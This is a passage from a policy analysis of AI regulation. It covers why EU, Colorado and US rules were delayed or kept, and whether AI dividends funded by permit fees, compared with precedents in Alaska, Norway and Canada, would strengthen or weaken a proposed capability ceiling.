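Late standards largely explain why the EU eventually delayed its high-risk AI rules but not its general-purpose ones. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in both. The Commission refused, and the general-purpose rules started on time that August, soon after experts had finished a code of practice for them. The high-risk rules had no such guide because the standards bodies had missed their deadline, so there was a practical case for delaying them as well as pressure from companies.

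Two facts complicate this. The general-purpose rules fall mainly on a few large companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules reach banks and employers in every member state, so European politicians had less to lose by holding firm on the general-purpose rules. The final law is also slightly more lenient than the practical argument required. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that under the proposal, the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. If the Commission had confirmed this on 1 January 2027, the rules would have started that July. The final law sets the December 2027 date regardless of when standards are ready, which gives companies certainty and quite possibly five extra months.

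Colorado cannot blame late standards in the same way. Its legislators spent two years arguing about who should bear the costs and liability, and industry won most of the argument. Lobbying also shortened the federal access period and probably helped defeat SB 1047. But the AI companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws lost in July 2025 and again that winter, when far more was at stake. This pattern fits Culpepper's account of business power better than Stigler's. The industry did well in negotiations over drafts and deadlines, but badly when senators had to vote in public on an issue where more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted regulators involved, according to one poll cited by Sanders and Schneier.

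The timing of elections explains less than public choice would suggest. Polis could not run for governor again, and the next European elections are not until 2029. A rival who disagreed with Biden's order revoked it, as in the models where parties alternate in office. Postponing a rule does appeal to any official, even when no election is near, because someone else then has to enforce it. Colorado's new law, for example, takes effect in the month Polis leaves office.

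Politicians often gave fear of falling behind as their reason. Colorado's technology companies warned that firms would avoid the state, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports, and the White House has repeatedly argued that state laws would slow America in its race with China. The fear is probably sincere, although companies have every reason to encourage it. It doesn't always decide policy. California kept SB 53, perhaps because every large AI company needs the state's market. And in June 2026 the White House took one of America's best models away from the public despite the race with China. Officials were willing to slow an American company when they could see a specific danger.

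### What survived, and what it cost

Most of the rules that survived require disclosure. Large developers publish safety plans in California, and from January they should do so in New York. Colorado's employers and lenders will have to tell people about automated decisions, and European systems have to label what they generate.

Disclosure rules put little burden on developers, and SB 53 may be the lightest case of all. Most of the leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so the law mainly kept them from going back on that promise. Audits, impact assessments, legal liability and bans on risky releases, which governments dropped in the same period, would have been more burdensome.

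But being easy to comply with was not enough for a rule to survive. Biden's reporting duty required very little of anyone, and it still ended with his order. And not every demanding rule failed. Under the EU's general-purpose rules, developers of the largest models have to test them for serious dangers and reduce the risks they find. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules are the best example in the table of a government keeping a demanding promise about advanced AI. They have two advantages: 27 countries would have to renegotiate the statute to change it, and most of the companies that carry the burden have their headquarters and employees, and make their campaign donations, outside the EU. An American capability ceiling would lack the second advantage.

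### From three years to ten

A rule's failure within three years can show that it was fragile, but surviving that long is weak evidence that it is durable. A rule with a 20 percent chance of failing each year has a 51 percent chance of lasting three years. A rule with a 6.3 percent chance of failing each year, the rate implied by Friedman's figure for Plan A, has an 82 percent chance. A rule that has lasted three years could therefore easily be of either kind. The gap is wider over ten years, when the chances are 11 and 52 percent. SB 53 has not yet completed its first year.

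The period has also been unusual because it includes only one change of president, between two men who disagreed on most issues, and because AI improved so fast that some rules needed revision. No government has yet tried to hold back, for years at a time, a product that was earning its companies large sums, as Plan A would require from 2035.

The clearest lesson is that rules with a delayed start are vulnerable to change before they take effect. Colorado's law, New York's law and the EU's high-risk rules all changed after adoption but before they were due to apply. During that period, companies have spent little on complying and nobody has benefited yet, so a rule has many opponents and few defenders. The increase in the US retirement age survived a twenty-year wait, but the people it would hurt were unorganised. Companies facing a pause in 2035 would be well organised, and if a 2029 law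 scheduled the pause, they would have six years to prepare for a vote to lift it.

Unlike the European rules, Plan A's pause would come after inspectors had enforced a rising ceiling for five years, so companies could not argue that the government was not ready. The European rules are next due to begin on 2 December 2027, and what happens then may make it clearer whether such readiness is enough. The standards should exist by that date, and a second postponement would be much harder to explain as a technical correction.

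## Whether payments from AI wealth would support the plan or displace it

Public choice theory predicts that politicians will share out AI wealth sooner than they will prevent AI disasters, because payments are quick and visible. Voters would notice if a monthly payment stopped, but few would notice if California repealed its disclosure rules for AI developers. Plan A proposes both sharing the wealth and preventing disasters. It predicts that the citizen's dividend would help maintain public support for a deal whose main benefit, an averted catastrophe, nobody would see.

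### The American proposals of 2026

Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York, presented his AI dividend as insurance. According to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, payments would start "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers". The money would come from government shares in frontier AI firms, from ending tax incentives to replace workers, and from a "token tax" on AI use (tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process). Some of the money would pay for training and for independent oversight of AI. Bores lost his primary in June, so he will not be in Congress to introduce the plan.

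Senator Bernie Sanders went much further that month with a bill for a one-time tax on the stock of the biggest AI firms. The public would own half of each company through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). The bill would also create a new regulatory regime for the industry, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026).

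Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion. Paying $1,000 a month to 340 million people would cost about $4.1 trillion a year and empty the fund in under two years, unless the shares rose very fast. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, each person would get about $1,000 a year.

The other three proposals appear in Saunders's essay *Everyone Agrees the AI Dividend Should Happen...and That's Kinda the Problem*, written in the same weeks.

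| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives, and when | Link to oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores: AI dividend | AI users and AI firms | Americans, once AI displaces many workers | Pays for independent oversight |
| Sanders: public fund | The biggest AI firms, in stock | Everyone, monthly | The bill also sets up a regulatory regime |
| Elizabeth Warren: levy on data centres' electricity | Data centres, plus a wealth tax on AI billionaires | Displaced workers | None described |
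| President Trump: federal stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Not settled | The public, which might be given "pieces"; no date | None described |
| OpenAI: public wealth fund | AI companies, which would donate shares | Every citizen; no date | None described |

Saunders expected most of these ideas to fail in committee. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the wealth fund as an idea in circulation. Trump also promoted a $5,000 dividend shortly before the midterms. Paying it to every adult would cost about $1.35 trillion. RedState's *Trump’s ‘Dividend’ Plan Could Work, With One Major Addition* (2026) argued that the dividend would need to be accompanied by tax and spending reforms.

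### Are payments replacing safety?

Saunders gives some evidence that they are. A year earlier, he writes, Washington's debate about AI concerned catastrophic risk and competition with China, and hardly anyone discussed how to share the gains. By June 2026 the debate centred on sharing them. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, built his economic platform around an AI dividend and told a crowd in Arlington that "we want our royalty checks". *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026) lists the rest of the platform, which covers the minimum wage, child care and medical debt but not AI safety. However, Knight was writing for a network that promotes basic income and may have left out what did not interest its readers.

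But the politicians who offered the most detailed payments also wanted restraint. Bores co-wrote New York's AI safety law. Sanders has called for a halt to new data centres, and so has Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas (Byrne 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*). Voters restrained the industry without being paid to. They considered 47 ballot measures on data centres in 2026, most of them to restrict construction. *Will New Taxes on Data Centers Pay for Expanded Benefits?* (Weidinger 2026) found that the side in favour of allowing data centres won only once, in tiny Harwood, North Dakota.

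These votes were about local building rather than how capable AI may become, so they are weak evidence of whether voters would support a ceiling. They do show that restraint can be popular when its costs fall on someone else. They also conflict with the payments, since a town that keeps out a data centre reduces what Warren's levy could raise.

Some experts would reject the choice between redistribution and safety. Saunders cites an assessment in which 272 experts judged that five AI dangers had more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results even with good precautions. One was inequality and unemployment, and another was the centralisation of power. A dividend might reduce both while doing nothing about an AI takeover.

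### Who would control the money

Saunders mainly argues that agreeing to share the wealth starts a larger fight over who controls it. Trump and Sanders both want the public to own part of the AI companies, but the left would spend the income on housing, health and child care, while the right would send everyone a cheque and give officials no say in it. Whoever won would run the biggest redistribution programme since Social Security. Saunders also worries about a government regulating AI companies while buying from them and owning part of them.

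The conflict of interest could be large. If a higher capability ceiling raised AI share prices by 10 percent, a $7 trillion fund of those shares would gain $700 billion, or about $2,000 for each American. Ownership also brings some power to restrain a company. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* argues that a public fund, or shares held by each citizen, gives people more control than income payments alone. A fund with half the votes could tell a company to slow down, but the fund's managers would have to justify the loss to everyone who receives its payments.

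Anton Leicht and Dean Ball reject both equity stakes and a universal income. According to Saunders's summary of their essay "Betting on Humans", they argue that nobody knows whether AI will end work or only rearrange it, so governments should avoid betting on either outcome. They would raise the general corporate income tax, end tax rules that favour machines over workers, make AI companies share data on employment, and subsidise firms that hire and train junior staff.

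Another advantage of a general tax for a safety plan is that its revenue depends less on a few AI companies. Saunders finds the package defensible but doubts that it could inspire anyone. He argues that people defend what they feel they have won, and that a company can take back a gift. He concedes that Bismarck's social insurance, which the German government introduced in the 1880s to weaken the socialists, lasted a century even though no one had forced the government to adopt it. But Bismarck, unlike a company making a gift, did not own the firms that had to pay.

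### Where Plan A's dividend comes from

Plan A limits how many AI chips and robots each country may have, and firms must buy permits for them. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the plan's rule for the revenue, which is to distribute the "majority of compute and robot permit fees" to all American adults. The dividend therefore comes from current permit sales, whereas a fund like Alaska's pays people out of investment income. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* cites a forecast in the plan's economics supplement that the permits will capture a large share of the surplus that AI creates.

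Accounts of the dividend's size and starting date differ. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander has it start at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035. Benzinga gives $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, also gives $45,000 in 2032. The starting date matters politically because a payment in 2032 could arrive before that year's presidential election. On either account, voters would wait at least three years after the 2029 deal for a dividend.

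The permit prices roughly support the opening figure. The review quotes a 2032 cap of 80 million American robots and a price of about $200,000 per permit. If firms had to buy permits for all those robots that year, they would pay $16 trillion, or about $59,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults. Distributing three-quarters of that would give each adult about $45,000, not counting any fees on chips.

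The later figures are harder to explain. From 2032 to 2035 the dividend grows 22-fold, while the economy, at the plan's rate of a little over 80 percent a year, grows about sixfold. The dividend's share of output would have to almost quadruple, though some of the gap may come from how the plan adjusts for falling prices. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, calls the economic model "relatively scrappy". The review's own guess is growth of 30 to 60 percent a year. Growth that much slower would be a problem for politicians who had promised people a million dollars each.

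### Would voters gain from a higher ceiling?

Plan A limits both the number of machines and the capability of the AI that runs on them, and the dividend gives voters a different interest in each limit.

Suppose the government doubles the cap from 80 million robots to 160 million. If the permit price then falls from $200,000 to $120,000, revenue rises from $16 trillion to $19.2 trillion and everyone's dividend goes up by a fifth. If the price falls to $80,000, revenue drops to $12.8 trillion. If the government abolishes the cap, permits become worthless and that part of the dividend disappears. Voters might argue about the size of the cap, but they would have a strong reason to keep one, much like the taxi owners in the earlier example, whose income depended on a limited number of licences.

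According to the review, there is a risk that Democrats would demand strict caps on robots to protect jobs, while Republicans would want high ones to create wealth. The Democratic argument would weaken with time, because only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox report. Everybody else would depend on income from permits, savings or relatives.

The capability ceiling is more exposed, because raising it would increase payments without adding chips. A firm will pay for a chip permit up to the difference between what the chip earns and what it costs. Suppose a chip earns $10,000 a year running AI at the ceiling and costs $4,000 a year to own. The permit is then worth $6,000. If a higher ceiling let the same chip earn $15,000, the permit would be worth $11,000. Permit revenue, and any dividend that paid out a fixed share of it, would rise by 83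 percent. In 2036 a candidate could promise to keep the caps on machines, lift the ceiling and pay every adult hundreds of thousands of dollars more a year.

Competition might instead pass some of that gain to customers through lower prices, which would also benefit voters. Alexander describes a dividend pegged to computing power. If the law fixed a payment per chip, a higher ceiling would not raise the dividend automatically, but Congress would have a large surplus to hand out.

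Voters would therefore gain from raising the ceiling early, as long as nothing went wrong, but two features of the plan make this less tempting. On Benzinga's figures, the dividend grows tenfold between 2035 and 2040, or about 58 percent a year, while the ceiling stays fixed, so voters' incomes would rise even if they left the ceiling alone. Voters would also have more to lose as they grew richer. The table shows the largest added risk of death that a selfish voter would accept in return for permanently doubling her income, assuming that a life on $1,000 a year is only just worth living.

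| Income before doubling | If each doubling is worth as much as the last | If each doubling is worth half as much as the last |
|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | 15% | 1.1% |
| $1 million | 9% | 0.05% |
| $10 million | 7% | 0.005% |

At $1 million a year, even the keener voter should refuse to lift the ceiling if she thinks doing so adds 10 percentage points of risk. But she should accept if she thinks it adds only 1 point, as she might well after several quiet years. The dividend makes safety more valuable to people who believe in the danger, but it gives everyone else a reason to vote to lift the ceiling.

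The payments abroad are vulnerable for the same reason. Alexander explains that other countries follow the plan's rules partly in return for a share of the wealth. According to Benzinga, the United States would start by paying an average of $1,200 a year to some 4 billion adults outside America and China. That comes to $4.8 trillion a year, or nearly $18,000 for each American adult. A candidate could promise to keep the money at home, and few voters would know which of the plan's inspections depended on the payments.

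### Alaska's dividend

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Legislators can spend the fund's earnings, but they would need another constitutional amendment to spend the principal. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend, for most of that time under a formula based on five years of earnings. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the earnings on state government.

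Despite the apparent political risk of cutting this transfer, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for it in 2016, after a collapse in oil prices left a budget deficit. The veto reduced each payment to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the dividend annually like any other spending, regardless of the formula in the statute. In 2018 the legislature limited total withdrawals to about 5 percent of the fund's value a year but did not settle how to split them between dividends and public services. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that November after promising full dividends. He has not been able to deliver them, and he and the legislature have fought over the split nearly every year.

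In October 2026 most Alaskans received a dividend of $1,200. Keithley (2026), in *PFD cuts leave money on the table*, calculates that the dividend formula would have given them about $3,900, and that the $1.8 billion difference was the largest source of revenue for the state budget. Keithley opposes the cuts because they take more from 80 percent of Alaskan families than the alternatives would.

The savings have lasted better than the payments because the constitution protects the fund's principal, while the dividend has no comparable protection. The fund holds more than $80 billion, but legislators cut the dividend by more than half once it had to compete with schools and the police for the same money. This is evidence against the simple prediction that politicians always favour transfers. Legislators might also cut a citizen's dividend if they needed the permit revenue for the army, and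 people without jobs could not make up the loss by working.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway saves far more and makes no direct payments to citizens from its oil wealth. The state puts all its net oil and gas income into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, which it invests abroad. Under a guideline that politicians adopted in 2001, governments may spend only the fund's expected real return, averaged over good and bad years. They estimated that return at 4 percent and lowered the estimate to 3 percent in 2017. The money goes into the ordinary budget and pays for roughly a quarter of state spending.

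The rule is a political agreement that any majority in parliament could drop. The Progress Party had campaigned for years to spend more of the oil money. When it joined a government in 2013, its leader, Siv Jensen, became finance minister, kept the rule and oversaw the cut to 3 percent. The fund had grown so quickly that even the stricter rule left ministers plenty to spend, which made restraint much easier.

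Norway kept its promise about how to spend its oil money but was much less successful at limiting oil production, which is an uncomfortable precedent for Plan A. In 1974 the government proposed holding output to about 90 million tonnes a year so that the new industry would not overwhelm the rest of the economy. Production passed that level around 1990 and was more than double it by 2004. Investing the oil fund abroad removed much of the reason for the limit, because extra revenue no longer had to enter the Norwegian economy.

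### Canada's rebates

Alaska and Norway shared the proceeds of something they wanted to sell. Canada came closer to Plan A by paying people to accept a restraint. From 2019 it charged for carbon in fuel and returned about 90 percent of the proceeds to households in most provinces. A single adult in Ontario received C$560 in the last full year, and most households got back more than they paid directly.

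The payments did not create many defenders of the carbon charge. *Limited Impacts of Carbon Tax Rebate Programmes on Public Support for Carbon Pricing* (Matto Mildenberger and colleagues, 2022) found that many Canadians did not know about the rebate or underestimated it. Telling people the true amount did not raise support in Canada and may have lowered it, especially among Conservative voters. Prime Minister Mark Carney ended the charge on 1 April 2025, shortly before an election, and the last rebate went out that month.

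Canada's experience does not show that Plan A's payments would fail to win support, because a $45,000 dividend would be hard to overlook. Canadians also saw the charge every time they bought petrol, but the rebate only four times a year. Plan A would be in a better position, since firms would buy the permits and voters would mainly see the payments.

### A dividend that leaves the ceiling alone

The revenue rule largely determines whether the dividend supports or undermines the ceiling. Suppose that in 2035, when each adult receives $1 million, a higher ceiling would raise permit revenue by a fifth.

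| What the government does with permit revenue | Extra payment to each adult in the next year |
|---|---|
| Pays it out at once | $200,000 |
| Saves it and pays out 5 percent of the fund a year, as Alaska withdraws | $10,000 |
| Saves it and pays out 3 percent, as Norway does | $6,000 |
| Pays amounts fixed in advance by law | Nothing, until Congress changes the law |

Saving the money weakens the temptation by a factor of 20 or more, but starting that way would be cruel. If the government began saving all the money behind Benzinga's figures in 2032 and followed Norway's rule, it could pay each adult only about $1,350 in 2033. The payment would not reach $45,000 until 2036, by which time most people would have been out of work for years. Congress could instead guarantee everyone a fixed basic payment from the first year of permit sales and save the rest of the money.

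Payments could also strengthen enforcement. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that governments could collect a token tax through the systems that already track computing power. Inspectors' records would then help raise money for voters, and Congress would lose revenue if it left the inspectors short of staff. But Alaska abandoned its payment formula in its first serious budget crisis, so the guaranteed payment would need a source of money that legislators could not divert each year.

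Congress could go further and allow payments above the basic amount only if an independent body certified that the ceiling had held. Voters would then lose money immediately if a president lifted the ceiling early. A party that wanted a higher ceiling would have to repeal this condition too, and would probably promise in the same campaign to use the extra growth to replace any lost payments.
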